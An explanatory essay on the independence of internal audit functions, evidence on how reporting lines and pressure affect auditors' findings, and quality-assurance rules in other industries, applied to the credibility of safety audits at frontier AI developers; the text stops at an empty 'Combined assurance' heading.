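# Independence and integration of internal audit, and the credibility of safety audits at AI developers

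## What is an internal audit function, and what makes it independent?

An internal audit function is a team that checks whether an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work, and reports its findings to the board of directors. The discipline dates from the 1930s, and such teams are now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). The team provides assurance, which is an evidence-based statement to the board or to outsiders about whether controls work. Developers of the most capable AI systems already buy some narrow forms of assurance, such as outside tests of a particular model or a security certificate. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was yet providing assurance about how a whole company governs itself, or about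 whether it follows its own safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards).

Boards need such a team because their non-executive members work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, even though the board is responsible for overseeing the company's risks and can replace the chief executive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, calls this a principal-agent problem because the executives know far more than the board overseeing them and may tell it what they think it wants to hear. More reports from the same executives won't fix this, but a second source of information might. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads the internal audit function, tells the board how far to trust that account, for instance by reporting that the method behind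 a risk estimate is flawed.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, though he soon returned. At a trial in 2026, Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had voiced extreme concern that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews releases (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). This testimony calls for some caution because Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, brought the lawsuit, and Zilis works for another of his companies. Schuett, writing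 before the trial, thought it difficult to tell what an audit function would have changed in 2023. Still, an auditor with access to the lawyers and a line to the board can find out whether the lawyers cleared a model by asking them.

### Two meanings of "internal audit"

People use the term "internal audit" in two ways. Loosely, it means any audit that someone inside the organisation carries out, such as an AI developer's engineers testing their new model for the ability to help with biological weapons. In corporate governance, it means a specific function, which Schuett distinguishes from the loose sense by its scope (the company's risk management practices), its purpose (independent assurance to the board) and its position (outside senior management's chain of command). The engineers' test meets none of these criteria. It examines a model rather than the way the company manages risk, and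 the people who run it may well have built the model.

A company can staff its internal audit function itself or contract it out. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, applies its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) in both cases. An accounting firm can therefore serve as a company's internal audit function, while the company's own red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) is not one. A developer that announces an "internal audit" of its safety work may mean a review by an internal audit function in this strict sense or simply a review by its own staff, and only the former implies any commitment to the auditors' independence.

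### The three lines

The three lines model is the usual way to describe how internal audit relates to a company's other checks. The Institute of Internal Auditors sets it out in *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, a 2020 position paper updated in 2024. At an AI developer about to release a new model, the first line is the researchers and engineers who built it and the executives above them, who together own the risks it creates. Risk, compliance and safety staff are the second line. They draft policies, advise on tests, monitor the results, and push back when a team declares a safeguard good enough too soon. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the builders ran the tests that the safety framework calls for, whether the risk staff's objections had any effect, and whether the report that reached the board matched the evidence, but they do not decide whether the model is safe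 to release. Schuett (2022) describes this role as supervising the supervisors in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which applies the three lines model to AI companies role by role.

The lines are roles rather than departments, so one team or even one person can hold a first-line and a second-line role at the same time. Schuett gives the example of a legal team, whose lawyers are second line if they only write opinions but first line if they are responsible for compliance. The same distinction applies to safety researchers at an AI developer. Building the filter that blocks dangerous requests is first-line work, whatever the team is called, and reviewing another group's filter is second-line work.

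Companies may blend the roles of model builders and risk staff, who both belong to management, but they must keep internal audit separate. A company may give its chief risk officer a direct line to the board, as the law requires at some financial institutions. But risk staff advise on management's decisions and help carry them out, so the Institute of Internal Auditors regards them as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. This is probably the most consequential point in the position paper for AI developers. A safety team that helps design a safeguard and then advises on the release cannot give the board independent assurance about that release, even if the head of the team meets the directors every week. The team can still give the board a lesser form of assurance, which may be well informed and useful.

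In internal auditing, independence means independence from management, not from the company. The Institute still expects auditors to talk regularly with the people they audit and to coordinate with other checkers, a practice known as combined assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, acknowledges that internal audit functions have some operational independence from product teams, but considers this too little for them to provide credible assurance on their own. This is compatible with the Institute's position, because the paper is concerned with assurance the public can rely on, while the Institute is concerned with assurance for a company's board.

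In a 2015 survey across 166 countries, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics point out that risk staff are often too close to the people who earn the profits and lack the expertise to challenge them, and that several layers of checking can leave everyone assuming that someone else has looked. There is some evidence for internal audit itself. In a survey of chief audit executives at 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units did, though the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

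### What the profession's rules require

The *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which are professional rules rather than law, turn the general idea of independence into specific duties. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' timetable, assessors have judged audit functions against them since 9 January 2025. The Standards use "must" for the duties of auditors. Because a professional body cannot command boards and executives, the rules for them appear as "essential conditions".

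An audit function begins with a mandate, meaning its authority, role and responsibilities. Under Standards 6.1 to 6.3, the board grants the mandate, the chief audit executive records it in a charter, and the board approves the charter, the audit plan, the budget and the staffing. The source of the mandate matters because an executive who gives an auditor authority can also take it away. Board members also meet the chief audit executive without senior management present, which the Institute of Internal Auditors advises at least once a year and preferably every quarter. The Institute's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) explains that "the board" in these rules normally means the audit committee where the function answers to one.

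Principle 7 makes the board responsible for protecting the function's independence, and Standard 7.1 sets out the requirements. The board sets up a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive, authorises that person's appointment and removal, and requires that they hold a position senior enough to work without interference from management. The chief audit executive must confirm to the board at least once a year that the function is independent, and must report any incident that may have impaired its independence and what they did about it.

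The board has less control over the chief audit executive's performance review and pay, on which the Institute of Internal Auditors asks it only to give input to senior management. An executive who cannot dismiss the chief audit executive may therefore still strongly influence that person's bonus.

The Institute also lists situations that may impair independence. Applied to the AI developer, they would look like this:

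- The chief audit executive has no direct contact with the board.
- Executives try to take the security of unreleased models out of an audit plan that the board has approved.
- Executives hold back test logs, or keep auditors away from the engineers who ran the tests.
- Executives press an auditor to soften or drop a finding.
- The budget shrinks until the function cannot do what its charter promises.
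- The function audits an area that the chief audit executive runs or strongly influences.
- The function audits an area that belongs to the executive (other than the chief executive) to whom the chief audit executive reports for day-to-day matters.

Companies sometimes ask a chief audit executive to take on other work, often for good reasons. The Institute gives the example of a new law that requires controls immediately when nobody else at the company knows how to build them, which is easy to imagine at an AI developer. If the extra role is permanent, the charter must record it and the safeguards, and someone else must audit that area, such as an outside firm that reports to the board. If the role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. So a chief audit executive who ran a developer's compliance programme from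 January to June 2027 could not oversee an audit of it until July 2028. The Institute says 12 months is a minimum and may be too short in some cases, which the chief audit executive is expected to raise with the board and senior management.

These rules are flexible in two ways. The chief audit executive, the board and senior management may agree that an essential condition is unnecessary, provided the chief audit executive documents the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. And where an organisation has no conventional governing body, the Institute's definition of "board" covers whoever holds the highest authority, which can be the head of the organisation. A function that reports to a founder who also runs the company might then satisfy the definition while doing little about the information problem that justified having an audit function. The chief audit executive would have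 to document how the structure limits independence, which would help an outside assessor but give the auditors no more power over the founder.

### Two reporting lines

A chief audit executive usually reports to both the board and an executive. Functional reporting, to the board, covers what the auditors examine, their budget, their findings, and who leads them. Administrative reporting, to the executive, covers day-to-day matters such as staffing routines and expenses. The Institute of Internal Auditors says administrative reporting gives the chief audit executive access to senior management and the standing to challenge it, and recommends that this reporting go to the chief executive.

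A conflict of interest can arise when the administrative line runs to someone lower down. In the Institute's example, a chief audit executive reports to the chief financial officer and audits treasury, the department that manages the company's cash. Treasury also reports to the chief financial officer, so a bad finding about treasury reflects badly on the person who approves the auditor's expenses and perhaps reviews their performance. The auditor can still take the finding to the board, but would be reporting on their own boss. An AI developer would have the same problem if its chief audit executive reported to the head of research and audited the tests that research teams run on new models.

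The rule exempts the chief executive, partly out of necessity. Everyone in the company ultimately reports to the chief executive, so without the exemption an auditor with any administrative boss could not audit anything. But the conflict of interest remains. If a chief executive overrules the safety staff and releases a model, an auditor who reviews that decision is auditing their own administrative superior and depends entirely on the board for protection.

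### Independence and objectivity

The Institute of Internal Auditors defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the function's ability to work without bias. This concerns the function's position, which the section has covered so far. The institute defines objectivity as an unbiased mental attitude, which is a quality of the individual auditor. A board can establish independence by formal decision but can only encourage objectivity, and either can exist without the other.

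Suppose the AI developer has an audit function that answers to the board, and the function hires an engineer who ran the company's dangerous-capability tests until six months ago. The function is independent, but the engineer is presumed not to be objective if assigned to audit those tests. People tend to overlook mistakes in their own work, and a separate rule (Standard 2.2) presumes bias in any auditor who gives assurance about an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. Now suppose a scrupulous safety researcher, who would write down an unwelcome result, reports to the head of research. That researcher is objective but has no independence. The company may never find out how objective they are, because the head of research decides which results are reported to more senior people.

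The Institute tells auditors to avoid or mitigate perceived impairments as well as actual ones. It warns about financial ties such as investments, and about pay that depends mainly on the opinion of the people being audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. An auditor whose savings depend on a successful release has a reason to hope that the safeguards work, even if the auditor reports to the board.

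### Detecting a flaw and reporting it

How much any of this matters depends on what makes an audit good. The economist Linda DeAngelo gave what is still one of the two most cited definitions. Audit quality, for DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, is the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Write d for the chance that the auditor detects a flaw that exists, and r for the chance that the auditor reports a flaw once detected. Quality is then

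q = d × r.

Suppose one team of auditors would detect 80% of serious flaws in a developer's safety tests but report only half of those it detects. Its quality, the share of serious flaws it both detects and reports, is 0.4. A less skilled team that detects half and reports 80% of those also scores 0.4. Independence improves quality more when auditors are better at detecting flaws. If better protection from management led both teams to report everything they found, the skilled team's score would rise to 0.8 and the other's only to 0.5.

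The definition also gives a way to judge a clean report. Simunic and Stein (1986) argue in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* that readers revise their prior estimate of the chance of error according to the credibility of the auditor. If one release in five has a serious flaw and auditors never raise false alarms, a clean report from auditors with a quality of 0.4 lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 13%. With a quality of 0.8, the chance falls to about 5%. The two reports look identical from the outside, so the reader has to estimate d and r from what is visible about the auditors' skills, their access, and who can fire them.

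Most of the impairments on the Institute's list lower one factor of the product, either the chance of detection (d) or the chance of a report (r). Missing logs and a thin budget lower d, while fear and pressure to drop a finding lower r. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the affair had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three were not internal auditors, and the two sides disagree about what happened. But if the researchers are right about their colleagues, r has fallen at OpenAI without any change in d.

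One part of DeAngelo's theory, which is about accounting firms, does not carry over to internal audit. An accounting firm with many clients expects future profits from all of them, and it risks losing those clients if it hides a breach to please one. The expected profits work like a bond that the firm forfeits if it is caught cheating, so DeAngelo concluded that larger firms would be more independent. (Simunic and Stein found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague.) An in-house audit function has one client and no such bond. Its members need some other reason to report unwelcome findings, such as their own integrity or the board's control over their appointment and budget.

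DeAngelo's definition doesn't penalize false alarms, which matter when a finding can delay a product. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, attribute the other much-cited definition to DeFond and Zhang, for whom a better audit gives greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. DeAngelo's version is more useful for questions about structure because it separates finding a problem from reporting it, and a change of structure can improve one while worsening the other. The two also affect each other. An auditor who expects a finding to lead to nothing has less reason to look hard, and engineers may be less open with an auditor who they know will tell the board.

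## Do reporting lines change what internal auditors report?

DeAngelo's definition implies that independence matters more when auditors are good at detecting flaws. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this idea on company accounts in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. They surveyed 189 chief audit executives at Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, about the 2009 financial year, and compared the answers with signs that managers had made profits look better than they were.

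One such sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are accounting entries for income or costs recorded before the cash changes hands, such as a sale that the customer will pay for next year. They involve judgement, which gives managers room to make a year look better than it was. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals would normally be and treat the difference as a warning sign. This measure is noisy because a company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons.

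Abbott and colleagues measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit function's budgeted resources, presumably because better auditors cost more. For independence, they looked mainly at how much influence the audit committee had over the function compared with management, across several areas of oversight. Without its control variables, a model of this kind looks like this:

F = a + b·C + c·I + e·(C × I)

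F is the quality of the accounts, C is competence, I is independence, and the researchers estimate the other letters from the data. One more unit of independence improves the accounts by c + e·C. If e is zero, independence helps a weak team as much as a strong one. Abbott and colleagues found instead that the auditors monitored the accounts effectively only where they had both competence and independence.

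This fits DeAngelo's definition well, though the study cannot prove that the auditors caused the better accounts. Companies choose their own audit arrangements, and a well-run company may have skilled auditors, an attentive audit committee and honest accounts.

### Formal lines and actual influence

The researchers measured influence because the usual measure of independence barely distinguished between companies. Earlier studies commonly treated independence as a yes-or-no question of whether internal audit formally reported to the audit committee. In a 2010 paper by three of the same researchers, 96% of chief audit executives agreed that it did. Abbott and colleagues warn that such a formal line may be ceremonial. They were more interested in whether auditors had reason to fear reprisals from management, which depends on who actually has power over them.

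In a sample of mostly large US companies, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) found that internal audit formally reported to the audit committee at 51% in 2000 and at more than 90% from 2004 onwards. The largest jump came around 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The balance of power inside companies probably did not change as fast as the organisation charts. Ege quotes an audit committee member at one listed company who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but that "in reality, he reports to the CEO."

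Performance reviews show a similar pattern. In the 2015 survey across 166 countries that Rittenberg describes in *Ethics and Pressure*, 2,387 respondents said who ultimately evaluates the chief audit executive, and 49% named the chief executive or another part of management. So outsiders don't learn much when an AI developer announces that its head of safety reports to the board. They would also need to know who reviews that person's work, sets the budget, and decides what the team may look at.

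### One score for two qualities

Before Abbott and colleagues, researchers tended to combine competence and independence into a single score. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, built theirs from six components, based on the US standard that external auditors (the accounting firms that check a company's accounts) use to judge an internal audit function. Companies with higher scores showed less sign of managing their earnings, as measured by abnormal accruals and by how often they met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, which looks suspicious when it happens too regularly.

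Abbott and colleagues nevertheless describe this evidence as mixed, and they suspect that the equal weights in the score are the reason. An average treats competence and independence as substitutes. Suppose one audit function scores 1 for competence and 0 for independence, while another scores 0.5 on both. Both average 0.5. By DeAngelo's logic, the two scores should be multiplied, which gives 0 for the first function and 0.25 for the second. The first is useless because its skilled auditors never report what they find, while the second has some value. A researcher who uses the average puts both functions in the same group, which makes any effect of independence harder to detect.

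Ege used a similar score to study credible allegations that executives had deliberately broken the law, for instance through fraud or bribery. The sample covered 617 companies from 2000 to 2009, with 1,398 yearly observations. For an otherwise average company, an audit score one standard deviation higher was associated with a likelihood of misconduct 0.5 percentage points lower, against a base rate of 1.6%. When Ege split the score into competence and objectivity, only competence predicted less misconduct. Among the individual components, only the share of auditors with professional certificates had a clear effect.

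This is the most awkward result for anyone who thinks independence is what matters. It may, however, reflect how hard independence is to measure. Only two ingredients of Ege's score bear on it: the formal reporting line, and whether the company uses its audit function to train future managers. For six of the ten years, nearly every company had the formal line. In a raw comparison, companies with misconduct did have less objective audit functions, and the difference disappeared only when Ege controlled for features such as company size, ownership and the make-up of the board. Some of those controls may be part of the explanation. A board strong enough to protect its auditors probably restrains executives in other ways too, and the statistics then give the board the credit. (One of the controls is interesting in its own right for AI developers: misconduct was more likely at companies whose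 founder was still chief executive.)

Ege could also count only the misconduct that came to light, in enforcement actions and settled lawsuits. If good auditors help expose misconduct, a better audit function would prevent some cases but add others to the count, so the figures would understate its value.

To see how companies respond to exposure, Ege matched 217 firm-years from companies with misconduct to 217 from similar companies without it. Internal audit functions at the companies with misconduct were less competent while it was going on. Their competence improved afterwards, apparently because the companies hired more experienced and better certified auditors. Their objectivity was no lower than at the other companies during the misconduct, and it did not rise later. The boards may have concluded that their auditors lacked skill, or they may have hired because that was easier than giving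 auditors real power over an executive.

Later work supports the finding on competence. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* (2023), a study of individual auditors' LinkedIn data, found that companies with larger, more experienced and better educated audit teams had fewer misstatements and fewer serious weaknesses in their controls. Companies with such weaknesses were more likely to fix them if they then strengthened their teams. Researchers can measure education and experience from LinkedIn profiles but not an auditor's freedom to contradict the chief executive, which may be one reason there is more evidence on competence than on independence.

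There is also evidence for independence on its own, but it is less robust. In Malaysia, Johl, Johl and colleagues (2013), in *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, at first found that better internal audit was associated with larger abnormal accruals, the opposite of what they expected. The relationship reversed when they excluded companies that outsourced their internal audit or had political connections. In the remaining companies, organisational independence in particular was associated with less inflation of profits. This result needs confirmation elsewhere because it depends on excluding part of the sample, but it could mean that independence works only where it is real and political connections don't override it.

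### Reporting bad news to the audit committee

Experiments avoid the problem that companies choose their own reporting lines, because the researcher assigns them. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, had 172 experienced internal auditors assess the risk of fraud in a case. The researchers varied the level of risk in the case and whether the auditors would report to management or to the audit committee. Auditors reporting to the committee rated the fraud risk *lower* than those reporting to management, even though the profession's rules are based on the assumption that auditors speak more freely to the committee.

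The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk directly to the committee, and Norman and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to this. That makes sense, because an auditor who tells a manager that the risk of fraud is high can discuss it with them, and the manager may still fix the problem quietly. Telling the audit committee is much closer to making an accusation. The managers will find out, and the auditor will still have to work with them.

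The experiment has no correct answer against which to check the ratings, so the auditors could have exaggerated to management and been accurate with the committee. The link to perceived threats makes this less likely. Norman and colleagues also tried fraud risk decomposition, in which auditors judge the components of the risk separately instead of giving only an overall rating. It did not bring the expected benefits, so a better rating method may do little for auditors who worry about the consequences of what they report.

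A company's controls can fail in one process, such as the approval of invoices, or because of its leaders' attitude, which auditors call the "tone at the top". A problem with the tone at the top affects everything the company does. Yet in another experiment, reported in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were less likely to classify such a problem as a material weakness, the most serious category, than a problem with a specific process. This may be because a missing signature is easier to document than an attitude. A missing signature is also easier to report to the leaders whose attitude is in question. An auditor at an AI developer would face the same choice between writing that a team had skipped a test and writing that executives regard the tests as an obstacle.

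### Auditors on their way into management

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground for managers. They hire promising people into the function, or move them there from elsewhere in the company, and promote them into management after a short stint. This gives the company talented auditors and, later, managers who understand controls. The drawback is that the auditors assess people who may soon be their bosses.

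Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function*, found that over half of companies with an internal audit function used it as a training ground for managers, and that external auditors charged these companies higher fees. In an experiment to find out why, external auditors considered internal auditors in such functions less objective, but no less competent. If external auditors trust the internal auditors' work less, they have to do more of their own, and the company pays for it. The fees show that experienced outsiders took the career incentive seriously, but they don't show that the internal auditors had held anything back.

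Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairs about how rotation might affect financial reporting, then tested the resulting ideas on company data, including the accounts themselves. Companies that rotated their internal auditors into management had significantly lower reporting quality. This is probably due to lost experience as well as lost independence, since auditors who leave after two years take what they have learned with them. Several safeguards reduced the damage, including stable leadership of the audit function and oversight by the audit committee. Oversight and direction from management also helped, which suggests that management's influence isn't always harmful.

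*An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of how careers and reporting lines interact. The researchers gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. They varied whether the internal audit function was a training ground for management and whether the auditors reported to management or to the committee. Each auditor assessed the risks and then recommended for or against the investment.

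When internal audit was a training ground for future managers, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the audit committee did. The reporting line made no significant difference otherwise. So reporting to the audit committee protected auditors' judgement, but only when they had a career reason to please management.

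The recommendations are harder to explain. Auditors in a training-ground function were more favourable to the investment that management wanted, as one would expect. But across the experiment, auditors also gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, which surprised the researchers. Norman and colleagues found something similar, with auditors giving the committee lower fraud risk ratings. However, they found this effect on risk ratings without any mention of promotion, so the two experiments do not agree entirely. Perhaps this is because a high fraud risk rating, unlike a high investment risk rating, implies that somebody may be a criminal.

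Neither experiment supports going back to reporting only to management, but they suggest that a board cannot make auditors candid just by changing who receives their reports. The auditors in these experiments seem to have considered what would happen to them after they reported, which depends on who controls their promotion and how the committee treats people who bring it bad news.

### Pressure to drop a finding

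Internal auditors have good reason to think about the consequences of what they report. Patricia Miller, a Deloitte partner, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 494 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). The sample size comes from the Journal of Accountancy, and the results come from the Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). Nearly 55% said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and about 49% said someone had directed them to stay away from high-risk areas. Nearly 32% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person. The pressure ranged from staff and budget cuts to threats of dismissal or physical harm.

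The global survey of the same year gives a lower figure. Rittenberg reports that 23% of 10,055 internal auditors had been directed at some point in their careers to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, while 65% had not and 11% preferred not to answer. The figure is lower partly because the global survey included junior staff, who were less likely than chief audit executives to report pressure. Auditors who had faced pressure may also have been more likely to answer a survey about politics. But the global figure may be too low. Among respondents in China, including Taiwan and Hong Kong, only 9% reported pressure but 26% declined to answer, and Rittenberg suspects that silence sometimes reflects intimidation.

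Both surveys measure attempts to change a finding but don't distinguish auditors who refused from those who gave in, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many findings were dropped.

Among chief audit executives who had experienced such pressure and answered a follow-up question, 38% named the chief executive as a source, 25% operations managers and 24% the chief financial officer. Another 12% named the board and 6% the audit committee, which are supposed to protect internal auditors. The Journal of Accountancy reported that Rittenberg blamed some of the problems in the North American survey on ineffective audit committees, and described pressure to keep findings from certain people so that they could have plausible deniability. Reporting to the board is therefore of limited use to auditors if its directors would rather not know what they find.

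Junior staff most often named the internal audit department itself as the source of pressure (44%). Some of this is surely ordinary editing, since Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced auditors may raise trivial issues or describe real ones badly. But a finding usually passes through several people. If a staff auditor, an audit manager and the chief audit executive each pass on 90% of serious findings, only 73% reach the board. Making the chief audit executive independent of management improves the last of these steps but may not improve the other two.

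In the global survey, auditors who resisted pressure rarely lost their jobs or pay. When respondents described what had happened to them or their teams, 33% mentioned exclusion from meetings and 18% mentioned lost opportunities, while demotions and pay cuts were mentioned by about 1% each. More severe cases do occur. *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'* (King, 2022) reports that 14% of internal auditors surveyed at a conference of the Institute of Internal Auditors in Australia said they had suffered sanctions for an unfavourable report, ranging from bullying by peers to dismissal. The profession's rules give the board control over hiring and firing, which offers less protection against the milder sanctions. A board would notice if an executive dismissed the chief audit executive, but it may never notice that executives have stopped inviting the chief audit executive to the meetings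 where they discuss their plans. An auditor who misses those meetings will also detect less.

*Internal audit quality and resistance to pressure* (AL Fayi, 2022) concludes that reporting to the board reduces such pressure. It uses the answers of 2,193 chief audit executives in the same global survey, 30% of whom had experienced pressure. Those with a higher reporting line had about 1.3 times the odds of resisting it. This result deserves little weight, however. The question about pressure covered the auditor's whole career, while the reporting line was that of the current job. AL Fayi also counted the company's lawyers as a high authority alongside the board, although lawyers are part of management and sometimes protect executives from audit findings. The model explains only 2% to 3% of the variation. The direction of the effect is also in doubt, because AL Fayi codes auditors under pressure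 as 1 and reports positive coefficients. In a standard logistic regression, this would mean that a higher reporting line goes with *more* pressure.

Two other studies that AL Fayi cites are more informative about who holds power. In Mélanie Roussy's 2015 study of how internal auditors cope with conflicts in their daily work, a threat to their independence comes from audit committees that have less power than top managers. Alzeban (2018) found that the benefits of a competent and independent internal audit function appeared only where the chief executive had no part in appointing the chief audit executive. Both findings fit the view of Abbott and colleagues that actual influence matters more than the formal reporting line.

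### From company accounts to AI safety

Nearly all the statistical studies judge internal auditors by the quality of financial accounts, which companies sometimes have to restate. A restatement is a public, dated admission that the earlier figures were wrong, so researchers can look back at what the audit function was like at the time. Safety findings have no equivalent to restatements. If an AI developer's tests miss a dangerous capability and nobody misuses the model, no correction ever appears. If somebody does misuse it, people may argue for years about whether better tests would have made a difference.

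There are also too few developers of the most advanced AI for this kind of research. Abbott and colleagues needed 189 companies to separate the effects of competence and independence, and Ege needed 617 to study an event that occurred in fewer than 10% of firm-years. Ege's separate analysis of misconduct unrelated to accounting, such as bribery, is probably the closest these data come to safety. In that analysis, a higher overall audit score still predicted less misconduct, but neither competence nor objectivity did so on its own.

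The evidence on pressure and careers should carry over better to safety audits, because it is about people's fear of consequences, which does not depend on what they are auditing. Among the smaller group of internal auditors who explained why someone had wanted a finding changed, at least 70% described an operational audit that would have reflected badly on important managers. Similarly, a finding that a safeguard does not work may embarrass the head of a research team, delay a release and cost the company money, without involving the accounts.

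Competence may be the harder problem at an AI developer. Certificates and years in internal auditing, which Ege used as measures, give a board little evidence of whether someone can spot that a test underestimates what a model can do. Many people who can spot this work in the teams that build and test the models, and may hope to return there. Hiring them raises the chance of detecting a flaw but recreates the training-ground problem, because the head of research could be their future boss. The results of Christ and colleagues suggest that a permanent head of internal audit and an attentive audit committee would help, though they studied financial reporting at companies where the auditors' skills were much easier to replace.

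An AI developer could test whether reporting lines change what its own safety staff report by adapting the experiment by Norman and colleagues. It could give the staff a file of test results that contains a deliberate flaw, tell half of them that their assessment will go to the head of research and the other half that it will go to the board, and compare what they write. An outside researcher could then ask each participant in confidence what they had noticed. The share who noticed the flaw is an estimate of the chance of detection, and the share of those who also wrote it down is an estimate of the chance of reporting.

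## What is gained and lost by joining audit to the quality system?

An AI developer can get skilled auditors by having its own technical staff review work in progress. This joins audit to the company's quality system, meaning the procedures, records and checks that keep its work to a set standard. Reviewers who sit with the engineers will probably detect more flaws than auditors who visit once a year, but they may find it harder to report what they find, because they depend on the engineers' goodwill and often have the same boss.

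Other industries have combined audit with quality work for decades. Their rules differ on how independent a checker must be from the work and who receives the findings.

### How other industries join the two

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that companies adopt voluntarily, often to obtain a certificate that customers ask for. ISO 9001 covers quality management in any kind of business, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. Clause 9.2 of each standard requires internal audits. According to the *AI Audit Checklist* from ISMS.online, a compliance software company, a company following the AI standard sets the criteria and scope of each audit, selects objective and impartial auditors, reports the results to relevant management, and keeps records as evidence. "Relevant management" means the managers responsible for the audited areas, according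 to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Internal Audit Guide for 2026*.

An engineer could therefore audit another team and report the findings to that team's manager. The engineer may well be impartial, but these requirements don't oblige anyone to report findings beyond management to the board. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives outsiders some evidence that a developer audits itself in this way, but they can't tell from it whether the developer has an internal audit function.

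US laboratories that test the safety of drugs and food additives, for instance on animals, face stricter rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), each laboratory must have a quality assurance unit, which can be a single person. For any given study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it, but the wording appears to let a scientist who works on one study inspect a colleague's.

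The unit inspects each study while it is under way and immediately tells the study director and management about any problem that could affect the study's integrity. At the end, it checks the final report against the raw data and signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections and of its reports to management. A reader of the final report can see that somebody checked the study, and when, but not what they found. Under the rules, government inspectors may look at the unit's procedures and inspection dates but have no right to see its records of problems or of what the laboratory did about them. This exemption presumably encourages staff to record problems frankly, but it also leaves the findings with the management that set up the unit.

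Nuclear power has the most detailed rules of the three, set out in Appendix B to the US licensing regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*). An engineer may verify a colleague's design but not their own, and someone other than the person who did a job must inspect it. Auditors must have no direct responsibilities in the area they audit. The industry's own standard, NQA-1, likewise has those who perform the work achieve quality and people not directly responsible for the work verify that quality, according to EFCOG's *NQA 1 Comparison Matrix*.

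Criterion I of Appendix B requires checkers to report at a high enough level to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". A company can organise itself as it chooses, as long as the checkers have this independence and direct access to the managers they need. But the managers responsible for an audited area review the audit results, and the appendix gives the auditors no route to the board.

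ISO 9001, a general quality standard, does not require this much separation. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, compared it with Appendix B and found one definite gap, in independent inspection. Appendix B was also more explicit about the independence of people who verify designs. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants, made a similar comparison in 2003 and found ISO 9001 less definite about audits, according to slides by the engineering firm Jensen Hughes. Both comparisons used the 2000 edition. ISO has revised the standard several times since, most recently in 2026, according to QMII's *ISO 9001:2026 Internal Audit Schedule*.

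In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a streamlined alternative to Appendix B that is closer to international quality standards. It would match the requirements to each component's importance for safety and could end the commission's oversight of some suppliers, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Only plants that repeat an earlier design, with no change to the safety systems, could use it. The commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considers the alternative adequate and would like the commission to rethink that restriction, according to the committee's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The restriction makes some sense, though, because a company can rely more on routine checks when it is building something that has already worked. Developers of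 the most advanced AI are rarely in that position, because each new model may do things that the last one could not.

### Combined assurance

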